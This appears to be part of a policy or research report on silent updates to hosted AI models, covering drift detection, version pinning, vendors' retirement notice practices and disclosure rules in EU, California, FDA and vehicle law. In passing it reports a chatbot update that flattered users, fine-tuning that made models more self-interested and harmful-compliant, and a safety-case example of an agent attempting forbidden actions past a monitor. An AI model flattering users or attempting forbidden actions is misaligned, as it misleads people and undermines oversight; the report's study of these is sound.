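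Eight changes in 23 days would be about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The two studies used different endpoints and different rules for what counts as a change, so the higher rate doesn't show that changes had become more frequent.

The method does not work on every endpoint. In a wider search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found border inputs on 73% to 78%, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they paid for extra reasoning. The method fails when a service hides the model's reasoning, because the first visible word then comes after many hidden ones. A monitor may also need to find new border inputs after each change, because the old ones may no longer produce ties.

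### A change is not always a decline

In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed, an unusually clear explanation for an alarm. The replies had changed, but nothing suggests that they had become worse. One of the changes in the 2025 tracking study was probably even less important, because the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not.

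The size of a change is only a rough guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with the models' scores on programming problems and found that it explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between services. Kübler and colleagues tested two ways of making Llama 3.1 8B cheaper to run. One switched 8.7% of the answers between correct and incorrect, but the gains and losses cancelled out. The other switched 9.0%, and accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points, which is small but far too large to be due to chance on so many questions.

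An operator can therefore sensibly use a monitor that needs few requests, then run a fuller test when the monitor detects a possible change. The fuller test needs many more requests because it has to measure how well the model does the operator's own work.

### How many tasks does it take to see a decline?

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a model's success rate has fallen from 80% to 77%. The operator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real drop of that size. If each version gets its own set of independent tasks, the number needed for each is:

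n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,900

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

The operator can use many fewer tasks by giving both versions the same ones. With separate sets, one version may get more hard tasks by luck. Pairing the versions on the same tasks removes that source of error, which is why Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls it a "free" gain in precision. Only the tasks on which the versions disagree then count as evidence of a difference.

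Suppose both versions attempt the same 1,000 tasks, and the successes fall from 800 to 770. If the operator knows only these totals, a drop at least this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. But if the operator also sees that 65 tasks went from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right, the evidence is much stronger. If the model had not declined, each of those 100 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a fair coin gives 65 or more heads in 100 tosses less than 0.2% of the time.

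The number of tasks needed depends on how often the versions disagree:

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Tasks needed to detect the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | about 430 |
| 6.5% | 3.5% | about 860 |
| 11.5% | 8.5% | about 1,740 |
| 18.4% | 15.4% (unrelated errors) | about 2,900 |

Pairing helps most when the new version behaves much like the old one, such as after a change to serving software. It helps less when a vendor switches to a new model, because more answers change, as in the Qwen update that Cacioli measured. The operator must also have saved the old version's result on each task, because that version may no longer be available when somebody suspects a change.

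Operators can gain further precision by running each task several times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that randomness in a model's answers usually adds more error than the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers can reveal differences several times smaller. Operators can also drop tasks whose results never vary. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions, and 5,604 of them gave the same result every time. Removing those questions cut the test almost in half but kept most of the answers that flipped when they quantized the model. Similar tasks add less information than their number suggests, so twenty letters based on one template are closer to one task than to twenty.

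### An operator's own regression tests

Software companies use regression tests to check that what worked before a change still works after it. They normally run these tests when they change their own code, so they would miss a vendor's update. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) therefore recommends tests and monitoring that track behaviour over time, not only at release. The operator of the insurer's summariser could save several hundred letters with the correct dates and sums, run them through the summariser every week and compare the results with the previous week's.

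Such a test would detect a large decline but could easily miss a moderate one. If the old and new versions disagree on a tenth of 200 tasks, the operator has an 80% chance of noticing a drop only if it is about six percentage points or more. Problems in rare cases are even harder to detect. If the new summariser omits a date from 5% of long letters and the test set contains 20 long letters, there is a 36% chance that the test will include no such omissions. The operator might not even have tested for dates, since the old model always got them right.

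Vendors have far more resources and still miss declines. Anthropic's first tests missed the 3% drop that followed its instruction to be brief. In its postmortem on the 2025 serving faults, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it could still complete a task. An operator who records only whether each task succeeded could miss declines for the same reason, and could reduce that risk by also recording retries, time taken and number of steps.

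An overall score can hide a change in one kind of behaviour. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested them for several undesirable tendencies. The training made the models more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but a single score across all the tests would have hidden this. One of the models gave almost normal answers with step-by-step reasoning on until 90% of its training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. An operator who tests a model only at its usual reasoning setting may therefore miss a problem that appears when the vendor or the operator reduces the reasoning to save money.

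Many operators cannot check every answer by hand, so they have another AI model grade them. Kaplan argues that an imperfect grader can still reveal a change, because its biases largely cancel out when it grades both versions the same way. This works only if the grader stays the same. If the grader is a hosted model and its vendor updates it, scores may fall even though the product has not changed, or stay level while the product gets worse. Regrading some saved answers from earlier rounds would show whether the grader has changed.

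## How far do fixed versions and retirement schedules protect those who rely on a model?

Version pinning protects an operator from most surprise replacements, but only until the vendor retires the snapshot. An operator pins a version by calling a named snapshot instead of an alias. The weights then stay the same, typically for one to two years, although the vendor can still change the software, filters and settings around them. On the retirement date the operator must switch to another model, which can cause the same errors as a silent update.

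### What pinning leaves open

If the insurer's operator had pinned the summariser, the newer model would not have replaced it without warning, and the staff could have kept trusting the dates. Pinning would not have protected them from changes in other layers, such as the router, the safety filters or the system prompt. People who stayed with Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in April 2026 still got the new instruction to be brief.

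Vendors can also withdraw settings that operators rely on. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 removed temperature and two other controls over how randomly a model picks its words. An operator who moves to that version can no longer set the temperature to zero to get steadier answers. The cheap text-only tests for detecting changes also use a temperature of zero, so Anthropic's newer models will be harder for outsiders to monitor.

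In November 2025, Google cut the number of tokens that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image uses for each input image from 1,290 to 258. Google announced this as a saving for customers and did not change the model's name. An operator who had pinned the model could not tell from the announcement whether the model now received less detail from each image.

Users of consumer apps can rarely pin a model version. ChatGPT's menu lists models by name, and OpenAI updates the models behind those names. On 10 February 2026, for example, it changed the style of GPT-5.2 Instant's answers but kept the name. When GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, Willison noted that there was "no deprecation period at all" for the models it replaced, and that old conversations opened in GPT-5. Sam Altman then promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal of GPT-4o, and OpenAI eventually gave 15 days.

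Businesses and developers get more time than other users. OpenAI let companies and universities keep GPT-4o inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April 2026, seven weeks longer. It removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its snapshot date, but developers can call that snapshot until April 2027. But developers who want the current model for ChatGPT's paying users must use the alias "chat-latest", which OpenAI says it will update regularly.

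### What the vendors promise

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, meaning one released as a finished product. The minimum is three months for image models and specialised variants, such as those for chat or coding. Preview models, released before the finished version is ready, may get only two weeks' notice. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons.

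OpenAI has not always given six months' notice. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down the remaining dated snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, three months later. Its list of retirements includes no safety or compliance reason for the shorter period. A customer started a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about the shutdown "without required notice".

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. The five retirement notices it issued in 2026 gave between 60 and 62 days, whereas users of Claude Opus 3 had more than six months in 2025. Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release, so operators know from the start the minimum time a new snapshot will stay available.

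Google promises at least two weeks' notice for preview models but gives no minimum for stable models. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, keeps finished models for 18 months. In July 2025, Microsoft promised at least 60 days' notice before it retired them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Gemini API | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice, finished models | 6 months (3 for some variants) | 60 days | None stated | 60 days (in 2025) |
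| Minimum notice, previews | About 2 weeks | None stated | 2 weeks | 30 days |
| Life of a snapshot | 12 months (GPT-5.4 nano) to 29 months (GPT-4o) | 12 months (Opus 4.1) to 25 months (Haiku 3) | 8 weeks (Gemini 3.7 Flash) to 17 months (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 18 months |
| After the end date | Requests fail | Requests fail | Requests often go to a newer model | Standard deployments switch to a newer model |

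Microsoft can automatically upgrade a model in a region before the new version is separately available there, so some customers cannot test it in that region first. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, doesn't switch customers automatically. It tells them to change their own programs before a model is retired, because requests to a retired model fail. For models launched since September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* promises either six months' or 45 days' notice, depending on the model.

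One model can have different retirement dates on different platforms. In February 2026, an Azure customer asked which of two dates applied to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, hoping to switch "before my prod goes down" (Patel, 2026). Someone replied that the February date was for ChatGPT and the March date was for Azure. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but tells those who use a cloud platform not to rely on an email. OpenAI now includes the shutdown date in the data that a program can request about each model, so operators can set up automatic alerts.

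### Google's redirections

The Gemini 2.5 Pro preview dated 03-25 shows how little protection a date in a name can give. Google released it to paying developers on 4 April 2025. On 6 May it released a newer preview, 05-06, and wrote in its public log that the name 03-25 would now lead to the new version. From 26 June both names led to the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google scheduled their shutdown for 2 December. Developers could call 03-25 for 242 days but got the original model for only the first 32.

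Google had disclosed the redirection in its log, but developers discovered it weeks later. They would have had to read the log on the right day to learn in time that their pin had stopped working.

Google still redirects requests from one model to a newer one, and no longer only with previews. In February 2026 it gave 11 days' notice that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then pointed that name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On 8 October it announced that requests for two stable models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash, now went to newer ones. Google had released 3.7 Flash only eight weeks before, and had given no earlier warning of the change in its log.

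An operator who relied on Google's announcements about Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had to keep changing plans. In a forum thread, *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a customer expected to lose the model on 17 June 2026 and pointed out that its apparent successors were still previews. The model remained available after that date, and on 18 September Google wrote that its 2.5 models "are not deprecated" and would continue until further notice. Google then deprecated the model on 2 November, in a notice reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. From 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro went to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

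Redirection keeps a service running, which matters if an outage would do harm. But when a request fails, the operator learns at once that the old model has gone. In Leveson's terms, the failure is feedback that corrects the operator's process model, and redirection removes that feedback. If the insurer's summariser had stopped working, the staff would have read the letters themselves for a day or two. Because its requests were redirected, they kept using it and missed a deadline.

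Google also sells the same models to businesses through Google Cloud, where it says requests for a retired model typically fail. Google therefore has no technical need to redirect requests, and could let customers of both services choose whether their requests are redirected or fail.

### The withdrawal of Codex

In March 2023, OpenAI withdrew Codex, a family of code-writing models, on much shorter notice than any of today's policies would normally allow. OpenAI had offered Codex to developers and researchers as a free trial version. On Monday 20 March, the company told users that access would end that Thursday.

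In *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor objected to the withdrawal of Codex, which about a hundred academic papers had used. Without the model, other researchers could not repeat those experiments, check a surprising result, or test whether a new method did better on Codex than an older one. After protests, OpenAI said that researchers could apply for continued access.

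The papers' figures still accurately recorded what Codex had done, but outsiders would have had no way to check them for errors. Researchers still have this problem. In October 2026, someone asked on OpenAI's forum for archived outputs and test data from the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, one of the two GPT-3.5 versions that Chen and colleagues compared. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose access to them for ongoing and comparative studies.

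OpenAI's present rules would help researchers who use finished models, because six months' notice is often long enough to complete an experiment. They would help much less with a preview like Codex, because OpenAI could now withdraw one with about two weeks' notice. Reviewers of a paper often take longer than that to ask for another experiment.

### What breaks in a forced migration

Operators fit their products to one model by trial and error. An operator whose model writes too little might tell it to be thorough, and a wordier successor given the same instruction would then write far too much. According to baeke.info (2026), which summarises a migration guide from Microsoft, a new model may write longer and more hesitant summaries, leave out fields that a program expects, or use its tools in a different order. These changes don't necessarily cause a crash or raise the error rate, so users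 may notice them before any automatic check detects them.

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) studied such failures in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, using prompts that asked models to detect toxic comments. They found that a model update could make a prompt less accurate and could change which way of writing it worked best. An operator who had compared several prompts on the old model might therefore have to repeat the comparison on the new one. An update can also help, as when GPT-4's June 2023 version began to work with LangChain's reply format.

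Some methods of controlling a model disappear altogether. Operators can make answers more predictable by writing the first few words of the model's reply, for example "Category:", and letting the model continue. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells operators to remove such openings because the model does not support them. OpenAI retires fine-tuned models together with the base models they came from. From January 2027, its self-serve customers will be unable to fine-tune new ones, so an operator who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will have to use prompts to get the same behaviour from its successor.

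Suppose a social network uses a model to score each message from 0 to 100 for abuse, and sends every message above 70 to its staff. The network gets 10,000 messages a day, and the staff can review 500. The old model flags 4% of messages, or 400 a day, so the staff can review them all. The vendor then retires this model, and its successor gives somewhat higher scores. At the same threshold, it flags 9%, or 900 a day. The staff fall behind by 400 messages a day, and after ten days they have 4,000 unread, which is eight days' work.

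The new model may nevertheless be better at finding abuse. Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 messages are really abusive, and that the staff pick messages from the queue at random:

| | Messages flagged | Abusive messages among them | Messages reviewed | Abusive messages reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, threshold 70 | 400 | 240 | 400 | 240 |
| New model, threshold 70 | 900 | 270 | 500 | 150 |
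| New model, higher threshold | 500 | 250 | 500 | 250 |

The new model flags 30 more abusive messages a day, but staff review 90 fewer abusive messages because harmless ones fill the queue. With a higher threshold, they would review slightly more than before. The operator can find that threshold by running the new model on a day's messages and choosing the score that 500 of them exceed. A trial on just 1,000 messages would reveal the problem, since the new model would flag about 90 instead of 40, a far larger increase than chance would explain. Somebody would also have to read the messages to learn whether the flags are correct.

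The operator can at least tell from the growing queue that something is wrong. But a migration that makes a safeguard less sensitive can easily look like an improvement. If the new model had flagged only 2% of messages, the staff would have had a shorter queue and little reason to complain, while much of the abuse went unseen.

Automated graders cause a similar problem. Suppose an operator releases a new prompt only if a second model gives its answers an average of at least 8 out of 10. If a stricter or more lenient model replaces that grader, the same pass mark will reject good prompts or accept bad ones. The operator needs to grade a set of old answers with both graders and adjust the pass mark. OpenAI also scheduled its testing service, Evals, to close on 30 November 2026 and told customers to switch to Promptfoo, so some had to move their tests to new software while changing models.

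A replacement may not last long either. According to baeke.info, Microsoft suggested GPT-5.1 to customers who were about to lose the first GPT-4o snapshot on 1 October 2026. On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.1 from its own API six months later. Azure may keep it longer, but an operator choosing a successor needs to check its retirement date as well as its test scores.

### Why not keep old models indefinitely?

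Pinning a model to a fixed version also preserves its faults. Chen and colleagues found that the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 was much easier to jailbreak than the June one. Operators who kept the March snapshot for stability also kept that weakness. A vendor cannot train an old snapshot to behave better without making it a different model. The vendor can strengthen the filters around the snapshot, but the operator then no longer has an entirely fixed system.

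VentureBeat reports a stronger version of this argument from a critic of the campaign to save GPT-4o. He said the model's training had made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and that people's attachment to it was itself evidence of the problem. This may be true of some users, but it is a poor argument against keeping a snapshot for an operator who uses it to sort invoices, and it doesn't address people who had built useful routines around the model.

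Old models are also expensive to serve. A vendor has to keep a model loaded on its chips even when few people use it, and those chips could be serving a newer model. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. Google also cited capacity when it limited its 2.5 models to existing users in September 2026. In an email quoted in *Deprecation notice* (2026), OpenAI instead said it wanted to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler.

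Some customers would pay to keep an old model. AWS lets vendors charge more for certain models nearing retirement. Barking Iguana, a personal website, lists the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from December 2025 as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice its original price. OpenAI offers some developers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. These arrangements answer the objection about cost for large companies, but a small operator or a university laboratory may not be able to afford them.

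Operators who stay with one snapshot for a long time face a larger change when they leave it. OpenAI recommends that users of GPT-4.1 move to GPT-6 Luna, which is two generations later. An operator who had updated every few months would have faced smaller changes, but would have had to retest the product and retrain its users more often.

Frequent replacement also hurts users. The expert in the earlier example of an incompatible update would need about 13 months to make up her loss at 500 cases a month. If the vendor retired the new model after a year, she would have to start learning its replacement's error boundary before she had made up that loss.

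### Overlap, gradual migration and preserved weights

An overlap period lets operators run the old and new models side by side. Advance notice does not guarantee an overlap, since a vendor can announce a retirement before the replacement is ready. In its cloud service for the US government, Microsoft delays a model's retirement if customers would otherwise have less than 30 days to test its successor. A month is enough to compare the flags in the moderation example, but it is probably too short for a hospital that has to test a diagnostic tool on patients' records and get the new version approved.

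With enough overlap, an operator can migrate gradually. The social network could first let the new model score messages without acting on the results, and then send it a growing share of the traffic. If the threshold stays at 70 and the new model handles a share s of the messages, the number of flags each day is:

flags = 400 × (1 − s) + 900 × s = 400 + 500 × s

The staff can review 500, so the network could send up to 20% of its messages to the new model before the queue began to grow. This gives the operator time to adjust the threshold while most users still have the old system. A partial rollout would not reveal a fault that appears only in rare cases, and it costs more because the operator runs and checks two models.

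Operators can keep a version of an open-weight model for as long as they like if they run it themselves, but a hosting company may alter its copy. Operators who run their own copy must also pay for the chips and keep the software secure. On OpenAI's forum, one user asked the company to publish the weights of its video model Sora 2 before shutting it down. A vendor that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model if somebody later finds a dangerous use for it, and anyone can then remove its safeguards by further training. Publication is therefore easier to justify for an old, weak model than for a recent, powerful one.

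Keeping the weights privately avoids that risk and costs little, because storing a model requires no expensive chips. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It hopes to make past models available again but has set no date. Until it does, preservation doesn't help an operator whose product depends on a retired snapshot. It mainly helps future researchers and accident investigators, who could ask Anthropic to run the old model again. They would also need the system prompts, filters and serving software of the time to reproduce what users saw, but the promise covers only the weights.

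## What must vendors disclose when a system changes, and would disclosure be enough?

European consumer law requires vendors to tell people about many changes to a digital service. But neither that law nor the newer AI laws in Europe and California clearly require vendors to say which answers have become less reliable. Vendors may not know which answers those are, and a notice does little good if people ignore it or have no better model to switch to.

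### Why an update that fixes one problem can create another

Joshua Hatherley's argument about update opacity helps explain why a useful disclosure is hard to write. Developers retrain diagnostic models to keep them accurate, but Hatherley notes that models are so sensitive to their training data that even reordering it can produce a substantially different model. Retraining for a hospital's new patients can therefore change the diagnoses of patients for whom the model already worked well.

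The doctor in his example gets different diagnoses for two matching patients and needs to know whether the update corrected an old error or introduced a new one. Update opacity means that even experts cannot tell her why the two versions differ. This goes beyond the usual black-box problem, because a perfect explanation of today's diagnosis would still not tell her why the earlier one was different. He expects users who know the old version well and trust it to have the most trouble. He adds that a tired doctor may defer to the new version just because it is newer.

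Human experts also change their minds, sometimes without telling colleagues why, and Hatherley accepts that this causes similar problems. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, frequent and unexplained changes to guidance on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful. But a colleague can answer questions about why her advice has changed, and she affects far fewer decisions than a widely used system. A chatbot will also offer an explanation if asked, but that explanation would be a guess, because the new model has no record of how the old one reached its answers.

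### Hatherley's remedies and his objections

The usual ways of making opaque models safer do not solve this problem. Some tools highlight the parts of a scan that most influenced a diagnosis, but they describe only the current version and can produce reassuring explanations even for an untrained model. Testing can show that the new version is more accurate on average, but a doctor can still make worse decisions with it.

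Hatherley therefore considers three remedies designed for updates. One, a "bi-factual" explanation, would compare two actual outputs, such as this week's diagnosis of heart failure and last month's diagnosis of pneumonia from the same inputs. Researchers have done little work on such explanations. He objects that they would only approximate the models' real reasoning, so a doctor might get a plausible but false account and become too confident. They would also give her more to read.

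A simpler comparison could avoid the false account. The insurer's operator could run each letter through both the old and new versions and mark those where the summaries give different dates. The staff would then know which letters to check, though not why the dates differ. Running both versions doubles the cost of each summary, and the comparison becomes impossible when the vendor retires the old version.

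Developers could also issue an "update card" after each change, giving the new accuracy figures and describing changes in the training data, the error boundary, any biases, and how readily the model diagnoses a condition. Hatherley objects that nobody could keep this up for a system that changes every other day, and that the extra reading would add to doctors' burden. A card also describes the model in general and doesn't explain how the reasoning behind a particular diagnosis has changed. This matters less for the insurer's staff, who need to know that the summariser omits dates in long letters, but not why.

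The third remedy is to train the new model for compatibility with the old one. Hatherley objects that this tends to reduce the gain in accuracy, although MUSCLE avoided that loss for one update to Llama. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that doctors have no agreed definition of sepsis and no agreed test for it, so nobody can reliably count how many correct diagnoses an update has kept. Chatbots raise the same problem, because much of what people ask them has no agreed correct answer.

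Hatherley concludes that simple, understandable models may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions until someone finds better remedies. The developer of a small decision tree could tell a hospital that the temperature that triggers an alert had been lowered from 38.5°C to 38.0°C, and the staff would know exactly what had changed. Hatherley doubts that such models are always less accurate, and argues that people might make better decisions with them even if they were. This is plausible for predicting which patients will return to hospital, but small decision trees cannot do language tasks such as summarising a letter of complaint.

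### European consumer law

Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) covers changes to digital services that consumers use over time. National laws based on the directive have applied since 1 January 2022, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2019/770* (2019). They protect consumers who pay for a service and, in most cases, those who provide personal data instead. They do not protect businesses, so they cover an ordinary ChatGPT user in the EU but not the insurer.

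A vendor must keep its service up to the standard required by the contract and the law. It may make changes beyond those needed to meet that standard only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the vendor informs her clearly. If a change harms her use of the service more than slightly, the vendor must also tell her reasonably in advance, in a form she can keep, such as an email. She can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. She does not have this right if the vendor lets her keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and it still meets the required standard.

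The April 2025 update to GPT-4o was probably a change of this kind, because it changed how ChatGPT talked to people and was not needed to keep the product working. If so, OpenAI owed consumers a clear notice, and a release note about "subtle changes" arguably was not one. It is less certain that OpenAI also had to warn them in advance. A court would assess the harm objectively, so OpenAI's belief that the update was an improvement would not matter, but the court might consider a few days of flattery a minor harm. In practice, a company cannot warn people about a fault it has not noticed. The right to leave would also have been of little use, because OpenAI withdrew the update within about five days.

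The directive fits the removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 better. OpenAI knew in advance that people would lose the model, and many of them said its replacement was worse for their purposes. The exception for vendors that keep the old version available also gives them a legal reason to do roughly what OpenAI did when it restored GPT-4o, though only for paying users.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has stricter rules about changes, but they cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or medical devices, and they do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that on 24 July 2026 the EU published a law amending the Act, which took effect three days later. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in listed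 areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the Act's term for the company responsible for it) must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee or plan it, and if it either affects compliance with requirements such as accuracy and robustness or changes the system's intended purpose.

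*Article 43*, as published by the European Commission, makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. The 2026 law also amended this article, but the Commission's website does not yet show the new wording. *Article 13*, in the Commission's consolidated text, requires the instructions for use to list the changes planned in advance and state the system's expected accuracy and the maintenance it needs, including software updates.

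Schnurr considers a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a hiring tool and significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the vendor anticipated in the first assessment. Vendors therefore have a reason to define that assessment broadly, so that fewer later changes require a new one. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that they should cover changes to the model, system prompts and filters, which would include several of the changes that outsiders found hard to identify in 2025 and 2026.

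A planned change to one system can still cause harm in another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to rate patients' risk before surgery and a second to monitor them afterwards. The second system raises an alarm sooner for patients the first rated high-risk. The first system's developer then retrains it on newer data, as planned, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system hasn't changed, but it may now perform worse because the ratings mean something different.

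Suppose the monitoring system catches 90% of emergencies among patients rated high-risk and 60% among the rest. If the update moves 100 patients to the lower rating and ten of them later have an emergency, the system will catch about six of the ten instead of nine. Neither developer has made a substantial modification, and the hospital may be the only party able to see the problem.

An update like that of April 2025 would not trigger these rules even in 2028, because ChatGPT is a general assistant. As Schnurr points out, general-purpose systems usually have no first assessment to compare a new version with. But if a company had built a hiring tool on the alias for ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o, and the tool began to endorse whichever candidate the recruiter seemed to prefer, it might no longer meet the Act's requirements. The company, as the tool's provider, would have to notice the change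 and arrange a new assessment.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required vendors of general-purpose models to keep documentation for operators up to date, including information about a model's capabilities and limitations. The documentation does not have to compare a new version with the one it replaces, although an operator with an existing product needs that comparison most.

### California's SB 53

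California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report on or before the day it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning.

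The law does not define "substantially modified". Instead, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is large enough to report. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore set their own thresholds, but outsiders can read them.

The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which means the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Only listed kinds of incident count, such as an AI-run cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Harm from a chatbot that encouraged many people's bad decisions one at a time would not count, however large the total.

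If OpenAI released an update like the one from April 2025 today, it would have to publish a report only if the model exceeded the computing threshold and OpenAI classed the change as substantial under its own framework. Even then, the report could meet every requirement without mentioning flattery.

An older California law covers more updates but requires less information about them. According to a legislative digest published by CalMatters, developers must publish documentation about their training data before they release a generative AI system or a substantial modification to one. This law does define "substantial modification", as an update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, including through fine-tuning. The April update would probably qualify. Documentation of its data might have mentioned users' thumbs-up ratings, and an expert might have guessed from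 this that the model would learn to flatter.

### Stricter practice in medicine and cars

In the United States, a December 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a medical device together with a "predetermined change control plan", so that the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, asks the manufacturer to describe each planned change and assess its benefits and risks. The plan must also set out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and tell users about the update. The manufacturer chooses the pass marks for the tests before it sees the results.

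The plan's value depends on what those tests measure. The hospital system became more accurate overall but began to make errors on elderly patients. A plan that required only higher overall accuracy would have allowed that update, but adding a requirement of no drop in accuracy on elderly patients would have blocked it and protected the doctor who trusted the system's results for them.

The FDA also asks manufacturers to consider how planned changes affect one another. This matters because, by OpenAI's account, each part of its April 2025 update had looked beneficial when tested alone. A chatbot vendor could do the same, but it could not easily write a complete plan. The FDA's approach works best for a device with a narrow purpose, where the manufacturer can say in advance what counts as better. People use a chatbot for thousands of purposes, and a change that improves it for one may make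 it worse for another.

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates in vehicles. The EU has required new vehicle types to comply since July 2022, and all new vehicles since July 2024. Manufacturers need an approved system for managing updates and must keep records of the software in their vehicles. Before sending an update over the air, they must tell the vehicle's user the purpose of the update, any changes to the vehicle's functions, how long installation will take and what will not work in the meantime. Afterwards they must tell the user whether the update succeeded and what changed.

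The regulation also provides for an identification number for software that matters to a vehicle's official approval, such as steering software. If an update changes this software enough to require a new or extended approval, the manufacturer must change the number. An inspector can read the number through the vehicle's diagnostic socket.

A vehicle's number is more useful than Google's 03-25 label or OpenAI's system fingerprints because it changes when something relevant to safety has changed. Car makers can do this because regulators have already decided which functions matter. An AI vendor could do something similar by issuing a new version number whenever an update reversed more than a stated share of answers on a fixed public test, though the number wouldn't reflect changes in abilities the test doesn't measure.

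### When safety evidence goes out of date

Even a detailed safety report describes only particular snapshots, tested in a particular way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores for earlier models based on recent snapshots of those models, which can mislead readers who compare it with older cards. Suppose an old card gave a model 90 out of 100 for refusing dangerous requests, and a new card gives the current version of that model 94 and its successor 95. Someone who compares 95 with 90 will think the successor is five points better, when it is only one point better than the current version of the model it replaces. The other four points could come from updates in between or changes to the test.

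OpenAI warns that the policies, graders and data behind its tests change, so readers should generally not compare the card's scores directly with older ones. HealthBench tests medical answers and is little more than a year old, but OpenAI thinks it is close to the point where differences between leading models are mostly noise, and recommends a newer version for measuring progress.

Evidence can also become outdated before anyone has checked it. OpenAI predicted how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break its content rules by taking real conversations with GPT-5.5 and having Sol write the last reply. It predicted, for example, that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI had made similar predictions in GPT-5.5's card, but then changed its method too much to compare them fairly with what GPT-5.5 had done. OpenAI adds that such forecasts can become less accurate as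 people's conversations change, which can happen even if the model stays the same.

Outside audits have the same weakness, and so do safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. A safety case often combines several pieces of evidence, so the effects of small changes can multiply. Suppose a company argues that its AI agent attempts a forbidden action twice in a million tasks, and that a second model monitoring it catches 95% of those attempts. On average, 0.1 attempts per million tasks get through. If updates raise the agent's rate to four in a million and lower the monitor's catch rate to 90%, 0.4 get through. The risk has quadrupled, although each model's test results look only a little worse.

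An auditor can reduce the danger by stating which snapshot, settings, system prompt and filters the audit covered, and which changes would require a new audit. A hospital board that reads "valid for this snapshot until the vendor changes its filters" at least knows to ask whether the filters have changed. But the auditor depends on the vendor to report the change, since a board cannot tell from the service's name that its filters are new.

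### Vendors' reasons for saying little

There are two good reasons not to demand a complete account of every change. If a vendor makes 100 small changes a year and only four affect a particular operator, notices about all 100 would mostly waste the operator's time. At five minutes each, they would take more than eight hours to read. Vendors may also be unable to describe every difference between two versions. These are weaker reasons for giving no notice, since a vendor can say that it has replaced a model without knowing everything that is different. It could group minor changes in a monthly list and send separate notices only for changes that alter many answers on its tests.

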